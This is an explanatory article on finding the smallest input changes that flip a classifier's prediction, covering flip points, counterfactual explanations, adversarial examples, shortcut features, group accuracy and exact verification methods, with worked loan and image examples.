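# Using the smallest changes that flip a classifier's prediction to find learned biases and improve robustness

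## Decision boundaries and the smallest change that flips a prediction

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", or e-mails into "spam" and "not spam". Most classifiers learn from a large collection of inputs to which people have attached the correct classes, called labels. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and people can't simply read it off the numbers in a large neural network.

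One way to study a classifier's rule from outside is to take a single input and look for the smallest change that switches its predicted class. If adding two years to an applicant's age would change a loan decision from refusal to approval, age matters to the model for that applicant. If painting snow behind a husky changes the prediction from "dog" to "wolf", the model relies partly on snow, and the altered photograph, labeled "dog", may be worth adding to the training data.

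### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold to choose a class. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at zero, so a score of zero or more means class 1 and a negative score means class 0. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. An input's margin is its distance from that boundary, under the analyst's chosen distance measure.

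A hypothetical loan model uses two features, x and y, in comparable units. It computes the score f(x, y) = 3x + 4y − 20 and approves applicants whose score is positive. An applicant at (0, 0) scores −20, so the model refuses the loan. The decision boundary is the line 3x + 4y = 20, and the applicant's margin is the shortest distance to it.

Raising x by one unit adds 3 to the score, and raising y by one unit adds 4. The score rises fastest in the direction (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of straight-line distance in that direction adds 5 points. The applicant needs 20 points, so the margin is 20/5 = 4. Moving four units in that direction leads to the point (2.4, 3.2), where 3 × 2.4 + 4 × 3.2 = 20. The score rises more slowly in every other direction, so a larger change is needed. Changing only y takes 5 units, and changing only x takes about 6.7.

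For any linear score, the same reasoning gives the distance to the boundary as the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. A neural network's boundary is usually curved and has no such formula, so a program has to search for the nearest point on it.

### Flip points and counterfactuals

*Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) introduced the term "flip point" for any input exactly on the decision boundary. The paper's networks output two scores that add up to one, so a flip point scores exactly one half for each class and its prediction is undefined. The closest flip point to an input marks the smallest change that reaches the boundary. In the loan example it is (2.4, 3.2), and the vector from the applicant to that point is the flip direction. With more than two classes, an input has a separate closest flip point for each class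 other than the predicted one. Several flip points can also be equally close, as when an input is at the centre of a circular boundary, but the smallest distance is still unique.

When only certain features may change, the closest point on the boundary is called a constrained flip point. In a follow-up, *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), Yousefzadeh and O'Leary illustrated this with a 40-year-old unemployed man with two prior arrests, for whom a model recommends refusing bail. If only his age may change, the recommendation flips at 54. If only his arrest record may change, it flips at no prior arrests. The smallest change overall is to age 45 and one prior arrest.

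Looking up the nearest real person who got the other prediction, instead of searching for the smallest change, can overestimate the margin, as *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) points out. If the nearest approved applicant in the lender's files is at (6, 5), the distance is about 7.8, nearly twice the true margin of 4.

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, usually close to the original, that the model puts in a different class. The idea of using counterfactuals to explain decisions to people comes as much from legal and ethical concerns about automated decisions as from computer science. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, contains no legally binding right to an explanation. They propose that organisations offer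 explanations anyway, in the form of counterfactuals, which don't disclose the model's internal workings. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. This might help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

The philosophical background is David Lewis's 1973 work on statements of the form "if A had been so, B would have been so". For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs. They also named as a technical forerunner David Martens and Foster Provost's method, which removed words from a web page until a classifier stopped labelling the page "adult".

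A counterfactual describes the decision boundary well if it is both valid and minimal. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, call a counterfactual valid if the model puts it in the desired class. It is minimal if the change is no larger than necessary. In their example, a mortgage applicant needs $10,000 more income; advice to earn $50,000 more would be valid but not minimal.

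### Why the closest counterfactual may not exist

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary objected that the "closest counterfactual" is mathematically ill-defined when scores vary continuously. In the loan example, moving slightly past (2.4, 3.2) in the same direction leads to the point (2.4 + 3t, 3.2 + 4t), where t is small and positive. The score there is 25t, which is positive, so the model approves. The distance from (0, 0) is 4 + 5t, which is 4.5 when t = 0.1 and 4.05 when t = 0.01. Halving t always gives a closer approved point, so the distances approach 4, but no approved point is exactly that far away.

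A closest point on the boundary does exist, because the boundary contains all of its own limit points: a sequence of tied inputs that settles down to some location settles down to another tied input. Nothing across the boundary can be nearer either, since a straight line from a negative score to a positive one has to pass through zero on the way. (In principle a score can touch the tie and turn back without crossing, so that no flip lies just beyond. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary consider this extremely unlikely in practice.)

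Other work avoids the problem by assigning the boundary to one of the classes. Veglianti and colleagues assign ties to class 1, which makes (2.4, 3.2) itself an approval and therefore the closest counterfactual for the refused applicant. An approved applicant still has no nearest refusal. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) gives the general result that if the target class includes its boundary, the closest counterfactual lies on that boundary. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) uses the same convention for linear classifiers, but describes it as debatable and notes that a vanishingly small extra step would cross the boundary.

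The objection is right, but it makes little practical difference. A program can stop a very small distance past the boundary, and when every feature is a whole number, like a count of arrests, a closest counterfactual does exist. The important distinction is between the flip point, which is on the boundary, and the counterfactual, which is past it.

### When a prediction should change

A flip is a fault only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. The table below shows one edit to a dentist's appointment confirmation e-mail that a spam filter had correctly let through.

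| | The correct label changes | The correct label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The prediction changes** | Correct change: a fraudster rewrites the message to ask for a bank password, and the filter moves it to spam. | Oversensitivity: the dentist adds an exclamation mark, and the filter moves the message to spam. |
| **The prediction stays the same** | Undersensitivity: a fraudster swaps the dentist's link for one to a fake site, and the filter still lets the message through. | Correct stability: the dentist fixes a typing error, and the filter still lets the message through. |

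An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the model now gets wrong, although the correct label is still the same. This puts it in the oversensitivity cell. Searching for an adversarial example is nearly the same computation as searching for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but researchers still dispute whether the two are the same.

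Undersensitivity got its own name later. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes oversensitivity and undersensitivity as complementary errors, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both formally. In one example from the 2020 paper, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, but an overly stable model still classifies it as a 3. A search for the smallest flip cannot find this error because it returns only inputs on which the prediction changed. Finding undersensitivity requires a person or another source to supply the correct label.

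The same knowledge lets us sort counterfactuals into true and false ones. A counterfactual is true if the correct label changes along with the prediction, and false if only the prediction changes. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, show one of each for a network that classifies faces as smiling or not smiling. They had added a watermark to every photograph and usually made it bolder on smiling faces. The true counterfactual changes the mouth so that the person smiles. In the false one, the watermark is darker and the mouth is unchanged, but the prediction still flips.

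### Shortcut features and the accuracy of groups

The watermark is a shortcut feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Delzer and Bender collect examples of shortcuts that nobody planted. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. A pneumonia detector relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When several features predict the label, neural networks tend to rely on the simplest.

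Ordinary test accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly, is a poor way to detect this. Developers usually set aside part of the same collection for testing, so the horse images in the test data also carry the copyright tag, and a model that relies on the tag scores well.

Delzer and Bender measured how misleading validation accuracy can be. They trained a network to find breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. In the training and validation data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous images came from the other. The network's accuracy was 99.0% on the 200 validation images. On test data with equal numbers of all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, it was 55.3%, a little better than chance, and on the worst combination it was 9.2%. The validation errors were a small sign of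 the problem. The validation set had only two images of each rare combination, and the network misclassified both images of one rare combination and no others.

The remedy is to count separately. Split the test data by class and by presence of the shortcut feature, and compute the accuracy in each group. Here are invented results for a model that tells wolves from huskies:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
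|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Wolf on grass | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Husky on snow | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Husky on grass | 450 | 432 | 96% |

The model classifies 898 of 1,000 photographs correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 89.8%. Its average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies, is 61%, and its worst group accuracy is 20%. Many papers use "average accuracy" to mean ordinary accuracy, in which larger groups count for more.

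Real gaps are often smaller than in this table, but they are common. Waterbirds is a standard test set of land and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training on the version with a 95% match reached 90.7% accuracy on average and 64.9% in the worst group. Researchers now apply the same grid of groups to language-model agents. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned during training to associate a cue with questions it should answer by web search. When the researchers attached the cue to a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web instead of running code.

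To measure group accuracy, someone must already suspect the shortcut in order to define the groups, and a low score does not locate the cause. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara and Manickam, 2026) argues that testing image models on shifted data can expose a gap between groups without showing which regions of the image are responsible. A counterfactual that darkens a watermark does identify the responsible region, at least for that image.

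### Two meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robust" for two properties, which the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) treats as the field's two main branches. Adversarial robustness is stability under small worst-case changes. A model is adversarially robust at an input, up to a given size of change, if its prediction is correct and no change of that size or smaller flips it. The margin determines how large the change can be. For example, the applicant at (0, 0) keeps the same answer under every change shorter than 4.

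Distribution robustness is accuracy when the data shift, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) observes that it has no equally clean definition, because it depends on which shift is meant. The group measures cover one simple kind of shift, a change in how common each group is. If the four groups of wolves and huskies became equally common, the model's accuracy would drop from 89.8% to 61%. No mix of the groups could bring it below 20%, as long as the kind of photographs within each group stayed the same.

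A model can have either property without the other. A wolf classifier that reliably detects snow might place nearly every photograph far from its decision boundary and still fail on wolves in summer. More stability is also not always better. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct answer on 87% of test images even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then edited images by hand within that limit to change the digit a person would see. The model agreed with human labellers on 12% of these images. The guarantee held, but it also covered changes that altered the digit, so the model was undersensitive to them.

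Training a classifier to resist small worst-case changes can make it less robust to shifts in the data distribution. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses data in which one feature determines the label and another is only correlated with it. Training on worst-case changes can make the classifier rely more on the correlated feature, particularly when that feature separates the classes more easily. But when the correlation was only moderate, training with perturbations that cap the change in each coordinate reduced this reliance across a broad range of conditions. The analysis covers linear classifiers and the experiments use synthetic data, so the results are better evidence that both outcomes can happen than of which one to expect from a network trained on photographs.

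## Computing the smallest change

Finding the closest flip point is an optimisation problem with a constraint. For a classifier whose two scores add up to one, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary write it as

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z₁(x̂) = 1/2.

Here x is the original input, x̂ is the point we solve for, and z₁ is the score of the first class. The double bars stand for whatever distance measure suits the data.

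With more than two classes, the program solves one such problem per alternative class. For predicted class i and alternative j, the constraint becomes zᵢ(x̂) = zⱼ(x̂), and every other class must score lower. Without that second condition, the program could return a point where i and j tie at 0.2 while a third class scores 0.6. A classifier for the ten handwritten digits requires nine searches per image, and the smallest of the nine distances is the margin.

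Further constraints keep the answer sensible, for example by limiting each pixel's brightness to its valid range or requiring a count of arrests to be a whole number. For a constrained flip point, the program also holds all but the chosen features at their original values. Adding a constraint can increase the smallest distance but never decrease it, because it only rules out candidates.

### Three ways to search

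The distance is easy to minimise, but the constraint makes the problem hard. A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so it can have several local minima, points that are closer to x than all their neighbours on the boundary. A standard solver follows the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, and stops at whichever local minimum it reaches, which may not be the closest point to x.

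Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend an interior-point solver, a general-purpose tool for constrained problems. For whole-number features they add branch and bound, which first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement. If the answer is, say, 1.7 arrests, it splits the problem into one that allows at most 1 arrest and one that requires at least 2, and it drops any branch that can't beat the best solution found so far. If the solver fails, they alter the network until x lies on the boundary, then undo the alteration in about ten steps at most, following the flip point as it moves away from x. In their tests on a 2017 laptop, finding a flip point took under a second for images and about five seconds for census records with both categorical and continuous features.

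Wachter and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model's score, y′ is the target score, d is the distance, and λ sets how much it costs to miss the target. They solve this repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the result is close enough.

In the loan model with score 3x + 4y − 20, the refused applicant at (0, 0) has a margin of 4. With a target score of 0 and straight-line distance, the minimum lies 4 − 1/(50λ) units from the applicant. That is 3.8 units when λ is 0.1, with a score of −1, and 3.98 units when λ is 1, with a score of −0.1. Every round stops slightly short of the boundary, so getting an actual approval requires a target a little above zero.

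In the original paper on this method, Wachter and colleagues ran Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, from several random starting points and kept the best result. They enumerated only one yes-or-no feature, by fixing it at each of its two values in separate runs. The original paper therefore doesn't support Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's criticism that the method works by enumeration, which would limit it to a few features. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* gives a better argument for the constrained form. For many simpler models, including generalised linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers, that form reduces to or can be approximated by convex programs, which computers solve efficiently. Using these programs requires access to the model's internals.

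*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the score as linear around the current point. It jumps to where that linear score would reach zero, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats until the prediction changes. The loan model is linear, so one jump of (20/25) × (3, 4) reaches the flip point (2.4, 3.2). DeepFool then lengthens the total change by 2% to cross the boundary, which gives a score of 0.4.

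DeepFool seeks the closest boundary point, although the flip-point papers say that methods of this kind don't. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define their target as the minimal change and acknowledge that their greedy procedure may miss it. On one digit classifier, DeepFool's average change was 0.20 of the image's length as a vector, compared with 0.25 for a slower optimisation method and 1.0 for a single gradient step. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while the slower method took more than four seconds.

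### The distance measure decides the answer

All three methods need a distance measure, and the choice of measure can matter more than the choice of solver. The table shows the closest flip point for the same refused applicant under three common measures.

| Measure of change | Closest flip point | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (L1) | (0, 5) | 5 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | (2.4, 3.2) | 4 |
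| Largest single change (L∞) | (20/7, 20/7) | 20/7, about 2.9 |

Under the sum, the cheapest answer changes y alone, because y has the larger weight. When only the largest change counts, moving x as far as y costs nothing extra. Both features then move together, and each unit adds 7 points. (The distances in the last column are in different measures, so 2.9 doesn't make the third answer "better".)

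The same thing happens in neural networks. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) computed the smallest changes that make a small digit classifier label a 9 as a 4. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes favoured edits to few pixels, while minimizing the largest change did not. An explanation for a loan applicant should usually mention few features, which is a reason to use the sum.

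The closest flip point also depends on the units. If the lender records x in tens instead of ones, the score becomes 30x + 4y − 20, and the closest flip point under straight-line distance is about (0.655, 0.087). In the old units, x rises by 6.55 and y by less than 0.1. The model and the applicant are the same, but the advice has switched from changing mostly y to changing almost only x.

Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a network that predicts first-year law school grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. They looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. One student, predicted to do better than average, had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. When they measured changes in raw units and fixed race at a valid value, the smallest change gave this student a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grades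 span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an impossible change in grades counted as small. When they divided each squared change by a measure of the feature's spread, the result was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

Their preferred measure divides the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a data point from the median, and adds up the results. With this measure, the smallest change left the student's grades as they were and lowered the exam score to 32.4. The measure is a reasonable default, but it counts a change as small if it is common in the data, and such a change may still be hard for one person.

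Categorical features need separate treatment because they have no intermediate values, such as a point halfway between renting and owning a home. When Wachter and colleagues let race vary freely, their program returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for a feature that could only be 0 or 1. One-hot encoding, the usual approach for a feature with several categories, gives each category a number that is 0 or 1 and requires exactly one of them to be 1. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary impose that requirement during the search. The analyst still has to decide how far apart two categories are, for instance whether a change of occupation counts as much as a ten-year change in age.

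Even after all these choices, several answers may be equally good. If both weights in the loan model were 4, raising x and y by any non-negative amounts that add up to 5 would be optimal under the sum of absolute changes. Near-ties also cause trouble. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* warns that this measure can select entirely different features for two similar people. Wachter and colleagues offer the different minima from their random starts as alternative explanations. *CONFEX* (2025) describes a more systematic method, which solves the problem again with an added constraint that blocks answers close to the earlier ones.

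### Ships and planes

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* compares the computed distance to the closest flip point with estimates from three methods that need less computation, to find out how much accuracy they lose. For this test, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The network's inputs were not pixels but 200 wavelet coefficients per image, numbers that describe its coarse and fine patterns. It classified 84% of the test images correctly.

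The shortcut that takes the least computation estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the two scores by the steepness of that gap at the starting image. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, this linear estimate was too small by a factor of about 2. Farther away, it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more. A linear estimate is too small when the gap levels off on the way to the boundary.

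Searching along the gradient until the prediction flipped did much better than the one-step estimate. The distance it found was on average 1.06 times the computed minimum, although for 7% of the images the search left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. The farther away the closest flip point was, the more the gradient's direction differed from the direction to that point. DeepFool recomputes the gradient after every jump, so it shouldn't be judged by the poor result of the one-step estimate.

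The third comparison was with an attack that searches for the most convincing misclassification within a fixed radius, here 0.5. For one image, the attack ended at a distance of 0.494, while a flip point lay at 0.178. The attack uses whatever radius it is allowed, so reading 0.494 as the margin would overestimate the model's stability almost threefold. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so no attack with a radius of 0.5 could succeed, and an analyst couldn't tell from the failure alone whether the margin was 0.6 or 2.

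These results come from one network with smooth internal functions and heavily reduced inputs. The "true" distances are only the shortest ones the solvers found. Several optimisation packages almost always gave the same answer, and interior-point methods found a closer point for fewer than 5% of the images. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the distances are the smallest possible.

### Upper bounds and exact answers

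A flipped input at distance 3 proves that the margin is at most 3, but there may be another flip at distance 2 in a direction the solver never tried. The distance a local solver finds is therefore an upper bound on the margin, and a model can look more robust than it is when the solver misses closer flips.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a digit classifier with only 72 hidden neurons to measure the gap between the change an attack finds and the smallest change that flips the prediction. They started from the result of a strong gradient-based attack and used a verifier, a program that either finds a flip within a given distance or proves that there is none. If the attack had succeeded at distance 0.04, for example, they could test 0.02, then 0.01 if the verifier found a flip or 0.03 if it proved there was none. They repeated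 this until the upper and lower bounds on the smallest distance nearly met.

In the cases where the verifier finished, the attack's average distance was within about 12% of the proven minimum, but in many individual cases the minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Random steps before the descent helped little because the gradient initially led away from the best answer. Agreement among several gradient-based solvers is therefore a weaker reason to trust their result.

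Exact methods work when the model consists of straight pieces. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express each ReLU with a yes-or-no variable a. If v is the number going in, y is the number coming out, and v lies between known bounds l and u, the rules are

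y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y ≤ v − l(1 − a), y ≤ u·a.

Setting a = 1 forces y = v, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The network becomes a list of linear rules with some yes-or-no variables, known as a mixed-integer linear program. A solver uses branch and bound to rule out whole groups of on-off patterns until it has proved that nothing closer exists. With several classes, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) solves one program per alternative class and takes the smallest distance.

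The solving time depends on how many ReLUs can switch. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input v is always positive or always negative, that ReLU needs no yes-or-no variable. Tjeng and colleagues used this to check networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but mainly for the easier question of whether any flip exists within a small radius. For one digit classifier and a radius of 0.1 per pixel, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. When they computed this classifier's bounds without limiting the changed image to that radius, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. A search for the smallest change starts without a small radius, and *Partition-based formulations* could solve that problem only for its smaller digit networks.

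Tabular data are easier. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) used this kind of encoding to extract 3,755 explanations from ReLU networks, with average times of 0.06 to 0.31 seconds, depending on the type of explanation. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's networks use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so the encoding doesn't apply to them exactly.

The smallest change can also be computed exactly for tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions like "is income above £30,000?". The prediction can change only when a feature crosses one of these thresholds, which leaves a finite number of combinations to search. Because the score moves in jumps, there may be no input at which the classes tie exactly. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the closest input at which the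 desired class wins by a small fixed margin.

Their solver found changes that were proven to be the smallest possible for ensembles of 100 trees, in median times of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets. Requiring the changed input to resemble ordinary data raised the median times to between 9 and 43 seconds. If the solver stops early, it can report its best answer and a lower bound on the true minimum. Khouna and colleagues note that quick approximate methods sometimes recommend changes more than ten times larger than necessary, so waiting a few seconds seems worthwhile when the output is advice to a person.

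When a network is too large for exact search, an analyst can still find lower and upper bounds on the margin. Solving a relaxed version of the problem, which replaces each ReLU with looser but simpler constraints, gives a distance within which no flip is possible. On ten digit images and networks with ordinary or adversarial training, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that these lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from an attack.

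### Searching with queries alone

An outside auditor often can't see a model's gradients and can only submit inputs and read the predictions, but bisection still works. The auditor takes the refused applicant at (0, 0) and any approved one, say at (6, 5), and submits the midpoint (3, 2.5). The model predicts refusal, so the line between the two applicants crosses the decision boundary somewhere between the midpoint and (6, 5). Repeatedly halving that segment leads to a crossing at about (3.16, 2.63), which is 4.11 from the refused applicant, close to the true margin of 4. Twenty queries locate the crossing to within 0.00001.

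Repeating this from many approved applicants and keeping the nearest crossing tightens the upper bound. A line can cross the boundary more than once, and bisection doesn't necessarily find the first crossing. In the ships-and-planes network, most lines between images were simple, but some had several crossings, so it's worth testing a few points between the applicant and the crossing that bisection found.

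If the model returns scores as well as classes, the auditor can estimate the gradient by nudging one feature at a time. This takes few model queries for 20 features but far more for an image with thousands of pixels. When gradients are unavailable, *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* suggests the Nelder–Mead method, which compares the objective at a small set of points and repeatedly replaces the worst one.

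### A credit applicant

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary applied constrained flip points to credit histories released by the credit-scoring company FICO. They trained a network on 20 features to label people as good or bad credit risks. It classified 72.9% of the test set correctly. The network rated the first person in the data a bad risk.

They began with one feature at a time, and none of the 20 could flip the prediction alone. Of the 190 possible pairs, 29 could. Thirteen of those included the number of months since a lender last checked the person's credit record. With all features free, the reported closest flip point changed five of them:

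| Feature | Person 1 | Closest flip point | With whole-number limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts, in months | 84 | 105.6 | 111.2 |
| Accounts in good standing | 20 | 24.1 | 24 |
| Months since last missed payment | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Accounts opened in the past year | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Revolving credit burden | 33 | 19.4 | 8.5 |

Whole-number limits make some of the changes much larger. The burden of revolving credit, such as card debt, has to fall to 8.5 instead of 19.4. One line in the table is also suspicious, because going from 2 months to 0 means the last missed payment was more recent, which shouldn't count in anyone's favour. The flip may well be valid, but it looks more like a fault in the model than advice.

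The paper's results also cast doubt on whether this is the smallest change. Among the pairs that flip the prediction, it lists more than 20 accounts in good standing together with an average account age above 96 months. Read literally, that means going from 20 accounts to just over 20 and from 84 months to just over 96. Both changes are smaller than those in the table, and the other three features don't change, so the pair is closer under any sensible scaling of the features. Either the description of the pair leaves something out or the solver stopped at a local minimum. An auditor can catch this kind of error with little extra work by comparing the unconstrained answer with every constrained one, since allowing more features to change can never make the smallest change larger.

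## Producing readable changes for images

The five changes to the credit applicant's record are readable because every feature has a name. A small colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 brightness values, none of which means anything on its own. The same solvers can find changes to these values that flip the prediction, but the changed photograph usually looks identical to the original, and the difference looks like static when amplified.

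### Why the smallest change looks like noise

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 49,152 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and a photograph's score is 4.9 points short of the other class. Changing one value from black to white moves the score by only 0.01. Changing every value by 1% of the brightness range, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 49,152, or about 4.9 points, which is enough to reach the boundary, and nobody would see the difference. Random static of the same strength would typically move the score by about 0.02 points, because most of the increases and decreases cancel. The smallest change looks random but is closely fitted to the weights.

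A distance measure that favours changing few values doesn't fix this. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) cites attacks in which changing a single pixel was enough to move most images into at least one other class. A person can see such a change, but it doesn't explain the classifier's prediction.

Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how much of the problem this arithmetic explains. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews the dispute and offers an explanation based on where the training data lie. Realistic photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and those of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with a different prediction is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. Tabular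 records have fewer features with simpler dependencies, so a small change is more likely to produce another plausible record.

### Are these flips counterfactuals or adversarial examples?

Wachter and colleagues saw adversarial examples as counterfactuals under another name. They still distinguished the two because they thought the attacks used unsuitable distance measures and the altered images did not belong to any "possible world". Browne and Swift reject both reasons, because the one-pixel attack changes as little as possible and some adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed.

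Browne and Swift argue that the two searches are mathematically the same but differ in what the changed numbers mean. A loan applicant understands a change in income, but the redness of one pixel doesn't explain why a picture was labelled "building". They suggest searching over a network's internal features instead, if researchers can work out what those features represent. In their invented example, a picture of a building would have been labelled "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been active at 0.87 instead of 0.32. In 2020 they considered the problem of interpreting these features far from solved, partly because some neurons responded to cats, foxes and cars alike.

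Freiesleben objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples can't be the same thing, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For example, changing a 3 into a similar-looking 9 would change the classifier's prediction, and the new prediction would be right. An attack can also change a feature that people easily understand. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a loan applicant gets approved by claiming to own two more pets than she does.

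Freiesleben's second, less important difference is how close the changed input must be to the original. An attacker can use any sufficiently small change, but Freiesleben reserves "counterfactual" for the closest input with a different prediction. Suppose a higher income alone would flip an applicant's loan decision. Showing her a slightly more distant input that also changes her gender would suggest that gender affected the decision when it didn't.

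Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the methods themselves. For a linear score, they derived the change that Wachter and colleagues' method makes when it penalises squared distance. In the loan model with score 3x + 4y − 20, the refused applicant at (0, 0) moves by 20/(25 + λ) × (3, 4), where λ is now the weight on distance. As λ shrinks to zero, this approaches (2.4, 3.2), exactly where the attack DeepFool jumps. (The paper says the two agree at a particular nonzero λ, about 1.04 here. Its own formula then gives a score of −0.8, so the agreement holds only in the limit.)

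They also ran both kinds of method on income, bail and credit data, and measured how closely the methods agreed on which features to change most. On the income and bail data, rank correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00 for methods that search in the same way. They were lower when one method followed the classifier's gradient and the other searched through a generative model, which produces realistic inputs. For a neural network on the income data, DeepFool's correlation was 0.93 with Wachter and colleagues' method and 0.63 with a counterfactual method that uses a generative model. Agreement depended more on the search strategy than on whether researchers called the result an explanation or an attack. All the data were tabular, so these correlations don't carry over directly to photographs.

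These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben considers whether the new prediction is wrong, while Browne and Swift consider whether a person can understand the change. A slightly darker watermark that flips a smile detector's prediction is an adversarial example by the first test and readable by the second, and it is among the most useful changes to find when debugging a model.

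### What an unreadable flip shows

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that an invisible change can exploit a feature that helps predict the label, so it isn't necessarily a glitch. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With the two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary data, but a small change to the input can reverse its prediction.

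To find out whether image classifiers learn such features, they built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For each photograph, they picked a target class and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier predicted that class. They then labelled the photograph with the target class, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs with good accuracy. Since the visible content of the training pictures didn't match their labels, the network must have learned features from the invisible changes that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

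In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both on normal test images and under attack. A classifier trained on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features had almost no robustness. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that removing the non-robust features also lowered accuracy on natural images, which is expected if those features carry real information.

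Some unreadable flips don't use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have constructed adversarial examples of this kind. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust features. Some are small patterns entangled with features that people recognise, and others are artifacts of the dataset. The artifacts are the worrying kind, because a faint trace left by one hospital's scanner, for example, would be a shortcut feature.

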